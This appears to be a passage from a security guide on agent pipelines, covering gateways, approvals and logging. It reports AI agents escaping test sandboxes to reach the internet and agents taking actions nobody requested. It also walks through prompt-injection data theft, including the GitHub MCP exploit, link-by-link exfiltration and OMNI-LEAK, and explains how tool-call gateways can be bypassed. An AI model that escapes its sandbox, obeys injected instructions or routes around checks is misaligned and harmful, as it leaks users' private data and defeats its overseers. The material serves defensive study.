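OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and rebuilt Artifactory with tighter access controls. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to reach the internet through Artifactory. The rebuild had removed known weaknesses, but agents could still contact a service that could contact the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed several earlier signs of agents breaking out of their test environments. In a heading in that report, OpenAI nevertheless says it ran the evaluations "in a secure environment".

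METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate analysis that focuses on how the agents worked together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier weeks comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI says it is now creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access further and tightening control over the files that contain its models. It is also using more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning so that it can intervene sooner.

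Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that reached the internet without needing to break out. The prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The boundary existed only in the prompt, and the false statement made matters worse because the models took many of the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened, affecting three organisations.

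Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. It has promised broader continuous monitoring of test runs, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside partners. It also says testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A developer can first have the agent try to contact an outside address and confirm that the attempt fails. The agent has to run the command itself, because commands the user types in Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. This test would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations, but it might not have exposed the one at OpenAI, where a direct connection could fail while Artifactory still had outside access. To find that kind of gap, the developer has to list every service the sandbox can contact and check what each one can reach.

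## Gateways, policies, approvals and logs

A sandbox that lets the worker contact the repository server allows a request to delete a branch just as it allows a request to read an issue. A gateway is a program between agents and tools that checks each call separately. It can also hold the tools' credentials and record what the agents did.

### Three calls through one policy

When the worker requests a tool call, the gateway handles it in five steps:

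1. It identifies the caller from a verified token, since a caller can put any name in a request.
2. It compares the tool's name and arguments with the policy for that caller.
3. It allows the call, denies it or asks a person.
4. It records the call and the decision.
5. It forwards an allowed call to the tool, or returns an error that tells the model why the call failed.

Suppose the maintainer's public project is called `parser` and depends on a private repository called `build-tools`. In a simplified format, the worker's policy could look like this:

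```json
{
  "caller": "bugfix-worker",
  "default": "deny",
  "rules": [
    { "tool": "read_issue", "decision": "allow",
      "when": { "repo": ["parser"] } },
    { "tool": "read_file", "decision": "allow",
      "when": { "repo": ["parser", "build-tools"] } },
    { "tool": "search_web", "decision": "allow",
      "when": { "query": { "maxLength": 200 } } },
    { "tool": "post_comment", "decision": "ask",
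      "when": { "repo": ["parser"] } }
  ]
}
```

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue`, issue 214 in `parser` | Allow | The tool and repository match a rule |
| `read_file`, a settings file in `payroll` | Deny | No rule covers `payroll` |
| `search_web`, with a line of code from `build-tools` as the query | Allow | The query is under 200 characters |

The last call leaks private code to the search service. The policy lets the worker read `build-tools` and search the web, so each call complies, but the combination causes the leak. A rule that checks one call at a time can't take into account where the query came from. The maintainer could forbid queries that contain known secrets, but a query that paraphrases the code would still pass.

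A gateway can catch this by keeping a record across calls. When it returns a file from `build-tools`, it marks the worker as holding private data and from then on denies the worker's web searches or asks the maintainer to approve them. Rewording the code doesn't help an attacker, because the mark applies to everything the worker sends. This is a coarse way to enforce data confinement.

The worker then can't run harmless searches either, such as one for the public error message. It could search before reading the private code, or the developer could give the two jobs to separate workers. CaMeL avoids much of this problem by labelling each value separately, but its planner has to write a program in advance.

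Another approach is to compare a run with earlier ones. Rashidi describes Agent-Sentry, which learns the usual patterns of calls, applies fixed rules to sensitive values and has a model review unclear cases. In its developers' tests, it stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of legitimate runs through.

### Routes around the gateway

A gateway protects a tool only if every call to the tool goes through the gateway, a condition known as complete mediation. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes three ways to defeat a check that runs as a library inside the agent's process. Code in that process can skip loading the library, replace its checking function, or change the check's result before the program reads it. None of these requires a bug in the library. A model that can only request tool calls can't do any of this directly, but a coding agent with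 an unsandboxed shell may be able to edit the program that checks its calls.

In the bug-fixing pipeline, the worker can bypass the gateway more simply if its container holds a token for the repository host and can reach that host. A shell command can then do what the tool does. The developer should keep the token out of the container, make the tools accept calls only from the gateway, and use egress control to block other routes to them.

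A designer can easily miss a route, as Son did with Governed MCP, a gateway inside the kernel of an experimental operating system called Anima OS. The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system, but Son has withdrawn that claim. The new count is 59 paths, of which 43 go through the gateway and 10 need no check. The other 6, which include the calls that send and receive messages, reach protected resources without a check.

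### Where four designs put the check

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a policy check between the agent and its tools. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for this. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this instruction deceives the model, the model may also propose adding the tool that sends email.

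The legitimate change and the malicious one both start from text in a tool result. Progent doesn't try to distinguish them by their wording. It uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the calls that the old and new policies permit. It applies a change automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current policy permits and $A(P')$ is the set that the proposed policy permits. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, so the agent can't gain permissions unnoticed.

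On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. In these tests, the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore reflect how well GPT-4o wrote policies and did not depend on the solver's guarantee. Denying every expansion reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo slightly further. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

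Xiang and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate the model that updates Progent's policy, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar concern. Both seem to describe an earlier version without the solver's check. In the current version, an attacker who deceives the model also needs someone to approve an expansion of the policy. The concern still applies if approval is automatic. Shi and colleagues tested an attack that adapts to Progent and exploits users' mistakes, and report that Progent still made it much less successful. Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only the agent's written answer.

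*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) puts the check inside the agent framework, so Son's objection to in-process libraries applies. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a money transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, the program asks the user. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

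The AgentSpec paper describes a test on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, using rules written for those kinds. The test shows whether the rules recognise known dangers, but not whether they withstand indirect prompt injection. The paper reports that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe code, but its detailed counts show that the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or about 79%. Excluding two kinds of bug that the agent's code turned out not to contain raises the figure to about 91%.

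When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87.26% of the risky code. In a separate test with a household robot agent, the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

Rules that list forbidden commands are especially weak. Rashidi cites a study that found 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 such lists from GitHub were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The policy for `parser` denies by default, so the maintainer doesn't have to think of every dangerous command.

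Governed MCP first checks a call's format, the agent's trust level and the rate of calls, and looks for known attack phrases. A small language model then judges whether the call is dangerous, and the gateway applies 12 fixed rules. On 101 calls that Son had labelled, the gateway blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it blocked only 10 of the dangerous calls. The gateway runs in the kernel, which makes it harder to bypass, but its accuracy depends mostly on a model that reads arguments an attacker may have influenced. The gateway missed a command that would have hidden every file in a website's folder.

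The fixed checks take about 11 microseconds in total. The model's judgement took 358 milliseconds when Son ran it outside Anima OS, which would limit the gateway to about 2.8 calls per second. It averaged 2.6 seconds in a test on Anima OS with full descriptions of each action.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the protocol. A registry would give every user, agent and server an identity, and both sides of a connection would have to prove their identities. Each call would carry a record of who delegated the task, how risky it is and how sensitive the data is. A policy engine could then permit the call, deny it, or permit it on a condition such as masking part of the result. A server could also tell apart two agents working for the same user, which it can't do from a token that contains only the user's ID.

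However, the agent fills in the risk level and the sensitivity. If those values come from the model, an issue filed by a stranger could influence them. SMCP also lists its registry as a defence against tool poisoning, but the registry has the same limit as signed definitions. The evidence for the design is a worked example and a table that matches threats to mechanisms. Both clients and servers would have to adopt the design, and it relies on sessions, which the July revision of MCP removed.

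| | Progent | AgentSpec | Governed MCP | SMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | Between the agent and its tools | Inside the agent framework | Operating-system kernel | The tool service, using data the protocol carries |
| Who writes the policy | A language model, with optional fixed rules from people | People or a language model | The system's developer, with a model judging each call | The organisations involved |
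| Attacks tested | Fixed injections from two benchmarks, plus one adaptive attack | Fixed risky instructions | 101 fixed calls | None |
| Tasks lost | Little or none | 4.4 percentage points in the robot test | 9 of 64 harmless calls blocked | Not measured |
| Delay | No figure in the main evaluation | Milliseconds | 0.36 to 2.6 seconds per call | Not measured |

All of these results come from the systems' own developers, who used different tests, so the table can't show which design is safest. Only Progent's developers report an attack that adapted to the defence. Son lists the lack of outside attackers as a limitation.

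### Changes between approval and execution

A check can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the tool acts. This is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. Suppose the maintainer reads a test script and approves the command that runs it, but a process left over from an earlier test rewrites the script before the command starts. The command still matches what the maintainer approved, but it now runs different code. The same problem can occur with file paths if someone redirects a folder after the gateway has checked the path. Son says such races can happen on Anima OS when agents run concurrently, but leaves them out of scope.

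Rashidi describes a study that used 66 tasks to look for these flaws in LLM agents. Rewriting prompts, monitoring the checked data for changes, and merging separate steps into single tools together reduced the share of runs with a flaw only from 12% to 8%. Another study found the same kind of flaw in ten open-source browser agents. It occurs because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

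The approval should therefore cover the script's content as well as its name. The gateway can store a hash of the script when the maintainer approves it, as a host does to pin a tool definition. The tool then makes a copy that nothing else can change, checks that its hash matches the stored one, and runs the copy. If the tool instead checks the original just before running it, an attacker still has a short time to change the script between the check and the run. When the tool is given a path, it should open the file once, check which file it opened, and keep using that open file.

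A worker can also keep a permission it no longer needs. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that grants access for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. With such a system, the worker could lose access to `build-tools` before it starts writing the public comment.

### Asking a person

An approval prompt helps only if it lets the person recognise a bad call. For the search with the copied line, the maintainer would need to see the whole query, where it is going, and that the worker has read `build-tools`. The gateway should take this information from the call and its own records because the model's explanation isn't reliable enough. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues tested repeated the attacker's false claim in their approval requests.

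People who see approval prompts too often learn to click through them. The AgentSpec tests give a rough idea of how many prompts would be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 (about 17%) run because they were harmless. Every instruction in that test was supposed to be risky, whereas in ordinary work most flagged calls would probably be harmless.

In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, but that doesn't show how many approval requests a user would face in a working day. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, no attacks succeeded. But someone reviewing policies for a security experiment is likely to pay closer attention than a maintainer who wants a bug fixed.

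Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The review found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. It proposes letting the agent prepare its changes separately, so the user can inspect them together and undo mistakes. This would suit the code edits in the bug-fixing pipeline, but the maintainer can't take back a search query after the worker has sent it.

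Asking for approval may also reduce actions that are permitted but unwanted. Rashidi describes about 7,500 test runs in which researchers gave agents harmless tasks and counted their unrequested actions. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took fewer such actions than Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole difference.

Removing the sentence in the task that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. A policy might not catch these actions, because the agent already had permission to take them.

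### What to record

If a bad call gets past both the policy check and the human approver, the log may be the only way to discover it. The NSA's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also advises sending these logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring, which can raise an alert about unusual calls.

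SMCP's log entries also record the chain of delegation, the policy decision, and an identifier shared by all calls in one user task. The maintainer could use these to connect the search query to the earlier reading of `build-tools` and to the request that started the run.

Governed MCP makes its log hard to alter without detection. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the hash in the next. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could recalculate ordinary hashes, so the current version also uses a secret key. A new chain starts whenever the machine restarts, and Son has left linking the chains for later.

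Son's records store each call's arguments only as a hash. An investigator who suspects that a certain line leaked can check whether its hash matches, but can't read from the log what the worker searched for. The NSA's approach would record the query, but the log would then contain the private code too. The developer has to restrict who can read such a log and decide how long to keep it.

### The NSA's guidance of May 2026

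The NSA mainly criticizes MCP for leaving too much security to the people who implement it. Access control is optional, and many servers that check identity don't distinguish between permission to read and permission to delete. MCP also has no way for the parties to share information about roles with these permissions when they connect. A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without another approval prompt. The protocol doesn't require tokens to expire or specify how to revoke them, and its guidance on logs is so basic that many implementations record little or nothing. Floods of requests, or valid tasks that use a lot of computing resources, can also overload a server.

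The guidance refers to the November 2025 revision of MCP. The protocol no longer has sessions, so the warnings about stolen sessions now apply mainly to tokens and state handles.

A gateway can carry out some of the NSA's recommendations, but others need work elsewhere:

| Recommendation | What a gateway can do | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Group tools by the sensitivity of their data | Refuse calls between groups | Deciding which tools and data belong in each group |
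| Validate parameters | Check types, sizes and permitted values | Handling valid values safely in the tool's code |
| Filter outgoing connections | Limit which tools an agent can call | Blocking traffic that doesn't pass through the gateway |
| Run tools in sandboxes | Nothing directly | Confining each tool on its own machine |
| Sign messages and make them expire | Sign the calls it forwards and reject repeats | Verifying the signature at the tool |
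| Treat every output as untrusted | Limit its length and filter known patterns | Coping with injections that the filter misses |
| Log every call | Record the calls it handles | Recording what a tool does internally |
| Patch servers and scan for unauthorised ones | Keep a list of approved servers | Installing updates and finding servers that nobody registered |

Some of these functions conflict. If a server signs a result and the gateway then masks part of it, the signature no longer matches. The gateway has to sign the altered result itself, and the agent has to trust the gateway's version of the server's result.

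The NSA says that security proxies made for MCP are still limited and immature, and recommends caution with them, especially around sensitive data.

### One component that handles every call

A central gateway lets a company change one policy instead of updating every agent, but a mistake in that policy also applies to every agent at once. Rashidi found that all the enforcement systems in the survey assume an honest policy author, and none addresses errors in writing the policy.

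The gateway also becomes a valuable target. It has to read arguments and results unencrypted to check them, so anyone who takes control of it can read every agent's traffic and use any tool credentials it holds. The NSA advises using a local MCP server for private data to reduce the risk of leaks, but routing the calls through another company's gateway would lose much of that benefit.

Governed MCP denies every call if its language model is unavailable. This is the safe choice, but it lets an attacker halt every agent by disabling the model. A gateway that allowed calls during a failure would avoid the interruption, but an attacker could then bypass the policy by causing a failure. Governed MCP's checks also wait in a single queue, so an untrusted agent that makes many requests can delay a trusted one.

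If an attacker takes over the gateway, narrow credentials limit the damage, as they do elsewhere in the pipeline. Storing the log on a separate system, where the gateway can add records but not change them, preserves the evidence recorded before the takeover.

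## One attack traced through a complete pipeline

An attacker can steal private data through an agent without breaking any of its components. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a theft in which GitHub's official MCP server, the agent application and the access token all worked as designed.

### The GitHub case

The researchers connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to a GitHub account with several private repositories and one public one, a small Pacman game. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so they posted one containing instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, to look at the open issues.

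The model read the issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, which shows that the attack can work but not how often it succeeds.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Users who keep the prompts may not be much safer. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, a permission prompt appeared for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it.

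Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone. The NSA blames the broad access that users grant, which let the tools read private repositories and write to public ones. That explanation fits the case. The NSA also attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", but every tool in the demonstration was trustworthy.

Invariant Labs recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need. It also published a rule for its own security product that limits an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak, but in the bug-fixing pipeline it would also stop the worker from using `parser` and `build-tools` together, even for a bug that involves both. The rule checks only repository calls, so the worker could still send private code out in a web search.

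### What has changed since the disclosure

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls for secrets, such as access tokens, when the calls involve public repositories. By default, its remote server blocks calls that contain secrets, though most users can override the block. GitHub acknowledges that this doesn't stop leaks of other data, so the salary in the demonstration would still have leaked.

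In December, GitHub (2025) started removing invisible characters and hidden text from issues before they reach the model. An instruction in visible text still gets through. The same release added an optional lockdown mode for public repositories, which keeps the model from seeing content written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code. Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it would also prevent the bug-fixing pipeline from reading the stranger's bug report.

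Lockdown mode has also had flaws. Aikido, a security company, reports that faulty checks in versions up to 1.0.2 could let malicious users bypass the filter. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a caller binding failure in which a server shared by several users over HTTP ran the lockdown checks for all of them with the first user's credentials.

Since January 2026, the server has also filtered its tools by the token's permissions, according to GitHub (2026). A broad token still lets an agent do everything the attack requires, because the default tools GitHub lists cover repositories, issues and pull requests.

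Models have probably improved more than the permissions have. Willison describes a test in which Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios on coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, where software decides which actions to allow instead of asking the user. The attack's success against Claude 4 Opus is therefore weak evidence about current models. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious package presented as a normal step in running a project's tests.

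### The same attack in the bug-fixing pipeline

Suppose the pipeline starts with few protections. The planner and worker can both call every tool, the tests run directly on the maintainer's computer, and the repository server holds a token for all the maintainer's repositories. The maintainer allows all repository calls to run without asking for approval.

A stranger reports a crash in `parser`, claims that it depends on the private build settings, and asks for the reply to quote them. The stranger doesn't need to know that these settings are in `build-tools`, because the worker can search for them. If the models accept the claim, the request passes every boundary:

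| Boundary | Check | Why the request passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger to public issue | The repository host checks that the stranger has an account | Anyone with an account may report a bug |
| Issue to worker | The repository host checks the token | The token may read the issue, and nothing checks what the text asks for |
| Worker's report to planner | The agent application checks which worker sent it | The report is genuine and accurately repeats the stranger's claim |
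| Planner's next step to worker | The agent application checks that the worker has the necessary tools | The worker has every tool |
| Worker to private file | The repository server checks the arguments, and the repository host checks the token | The arguments are valid, and the token opens every repository |
| Private file to worker's context | None | The agent application adds every tool result |
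| Worker to public comment | The agent application checks for approval, and the repository host checks the token | The maintainer approved all such calls, and the token may post in `parser` |

None of these checks connects the private file with the public comment. The repository host records one repository as private and the other as public, but it receives two separate valid requests. The agent application handles the whole sequence, so it could connect the two if it had a rule to enforce.

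### Changing one thing at a time

The next table traces the attack through six variants of the original pipeline, each with one change. The outcomes are inferences from how each mechanism works, not measurements.

| Change | Does the private file reach the public comment? | Why | What the pipeline loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role limits stated only in prompts | Possibly | The model may follow the stranger's text despite its instructions | Little |
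| A container around the tests | Yes | The repository server reads the file and posts the comment from outside the container | Some convenience in running tests |
| A remote repository server with valid OAuth tokens | Yes | The maintainer agreed that the agent could read private code and post comments | Little |
| A plan fixed before the worker reads the issue | Yes, if the plan quotes a file that the issue names | The stranger can't add a step but can choose the file | The ability to change course after reading the issue |
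| A token for `parser` only | No | The repository host refuses to open `build-tools` | Fixes that need private code |
| A rule against sending private data to public places | No, if it covers every way out | The gateway blocks public comments after the worker reads a private file | Public replies after reading private code |

The container and OAuth guard against other attacks, but they don't stop a legitimate tool from carrying out an unwanted request. A fixed plan would stop the leak if it named the file in advance or allowed only files from `parser`.

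The narrow token is the better choice when the bug concerns only `parser`. If the fix needs `build-tools`, the maintainer has to rely on the rule about private data. That rule must cover pull requests, commit messages and web searches as well as comments. It must also apply when data passes between roles. If the worker reports private code to the planner, and the planner gives it to another worker, the gateway has to restrict all three.

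### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes an agent as vulnerable to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The token for `parser` removes access to private data, lockdown mode removes strangers' text, and the rule about private data blocks outside communication once the agent holds such data.

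GitHub's server provided all three. Users can also get them by combining separate servers that are each harmless alone, and Willison argues that vendors can't protect users who do this.

Willison thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest part to remove. In June 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which uses fixed rules to limit outgoing requests that could carry data. It doesn't stop an injection from entering the conversation or affecting the answer.

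Finding every route by which data can leave is difficult because even a choice between links can carry information. Claude's web-fetching tool was at one time limited to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and used it to get Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links one by one. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

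The bug-fixing pipeline must be able to send messages out to answer the stranger. The developer could instead have the agent draft the reply and the maintainer post it, but the maintainer would then have to check the text for private information.

Willison's condition applies only to data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still follow instructions in a stranger's text to delete files or add a security flaw to the code.

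He also argues that a filter that stops 95% or even 99% of attacks isn't good enough, because an attacker can keep trying until one works. No successes in 720 attempts is a much better result, but the test covered 72 scenarios and an attacker can write new ones. Removing one of the three ingredients still makes sense for valuable data, so that security doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

### Dividing the ingredients among workers

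A developer might let one worker read private data and another send outgoing messages, so that no worker has all three ingredients. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system. Its planner, called the orchestrator, assigns work to a database agent and an email agent. Neither agent is told that the other exists, and software prevents the database agent from opening a private table unless the current user has permission.

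The researchers placed an instruction in a text field of a public table. The attack begins when a user asks a harmless question that makes the database agent read that field. The agent retrieves employees' social security numbers from a private table and returns them to the orchestrator with a request to send them to the attacker. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent, which sends the message. The access control works correctly throughout, because the user has permission to read the private table.

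Each of five models went through 3,000 runs, which combined ten attacks in two versions with five user questions and three database sizes. At least one attack succeeded against every model except Claude Sonnet 4. One success is a low threshold for counting a model as vulnerable, and newer models have since replaced some of those tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment is better evidence that data can pass between separated agents than of how often it would happen today.

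Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. They tried 50 texts for each kind and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its role. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three.

Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Limiting each agent to the tools for its role left this rate unchanged, although it reduced the success of attacks through tool results from 43% to 34%. This supports the view that dividing up the tools doesn't secure the messages.

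The paper's evidence for protecting the messages is less convincing. It reports that cryptographic signatures reduced the 31% to 2.8%. A signature shows which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can also sign a malicious message. The paper also describes a filter that checks every message entering or leaving an agent, but its results show no effect of the filter on attacks through those messages.

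In the bug-fixing pipeline, a developer could use three workers and restrict what passes between them:

- The reader opens the issue and returns only a checked file name and line number.
- The coder works with `parser` and `build-tools` but never receives the issue or the reader's free text.
- The publisher posts one of a few prepared replies, such as "fixed" or "more information needed", which the coder selects.

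The stranger's words then can't reach the coder, and the coder can't put private code in the reply. Private code could still leak through the coder's patch, which will also become public, so someone has to check the patch before the pipeline publishes it.

### Experiments with several connected servers

Private data can also pass between servers without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) connected agents to eight trusted MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, web browsing and shell commands. They placed fake credentials in the data and searched later tool calls for them. The main experiment covered 147 tasks, five models and 3,615 runs.

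Some tasks told the agent to copy everything, so credentials had to be included. In the others, such as writing a summary, the agent could have left them out. Credentials still crossed a boundary in 11.5% of these runs with GPT-5.2, the lowest rate, and 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7, the highest. The rate varied even more by route. With GPT-5.4, it was 66.7% when data went from a browser to local storage and zero from one file to another.

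Many of these transfers stayed on the same machine, so the rates don't measure leaks to outsiders. The rates also omit credentials that the model encoded or otherwise transformed, because the search matched only exact text.

A general reminder about privacy did little, but detailed instructions with examples reduced GPT-5.4's rate of avoidable transfers from 13.9% to 0.3%. They worked less well with MiniMax-M2.7, whose rate of all transfers, avoidable or not, fell from 50.9% to 26.9% in a smaller test.

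Li and colleagues also tested software that blocks calls containing the fake credentials. On browser tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced the share of unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3%, with little change in the share of tasks completed. The test covered only 39 pairs of runs.

A frequently repeated figure for attacks through a malicious server is a 78.3% success rate against an agent connected to five servers. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) credits the finding to Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, and links to Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a company blog post that makes the same attribution. Unit 42's MCP research, however, concerns sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the client's model.

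The figure appears in *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), which cites Unit 42 for its work on sampling. That citation may explain the confusion. Maloyan and Namiot tested 847 attack scenarios, mostly adapted from existing benchmarks, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Four of their servers handled files, Git repositories, a database and Slack messages, and they built a fifth to test unusual uses of the protocol.

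In the tests on server numbers, the attacker controlled one of the connected servers:

| Connected servers | Successful attacks | Attacks that also affected another server's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The 78.3% therefore applies to models from 2024 connected to five servers, one of them already under an attacker's control, and not to any five servers. Maloyan and Namiot don't say which servers they used in the smaller groups. The increase may come partly from what the added servers could do. Adding Slack, for example, gives the attacker a new way to send data out.

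The paper attributes much of the danger to MCP itself. Attacks that spread between servers succeeded 61.3% of the time through MCP, compared with 19.7% when the agent called the same tools directly. The paper's explanation is that MCP doesn't isolate servers from one another, but direct calls don't isolate tools either, so the cause of the difference remains unclear.

The study also measured how restricting data flows between servers affected attacks and task completion. Without restrictions, the attack rate was 61.3% and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. Asking the user before data moved between servers reduced the attack rate to 31.7%, and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. Forbidding such transfers reduced the attack rate to 8.7%, but agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks. An instruction in the prompt not to move data without the user's confirmation reduced the attack rate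 only to 47.2%.

Maloyan and Namiot propose an MCP extension that asks the user by default, and they report an 8.7% attack rate for it. They measured the same rate when they forbade transfers altogether, so it is doubtful that the extension can protect that well while agents still complete 87.4% of their tasks.
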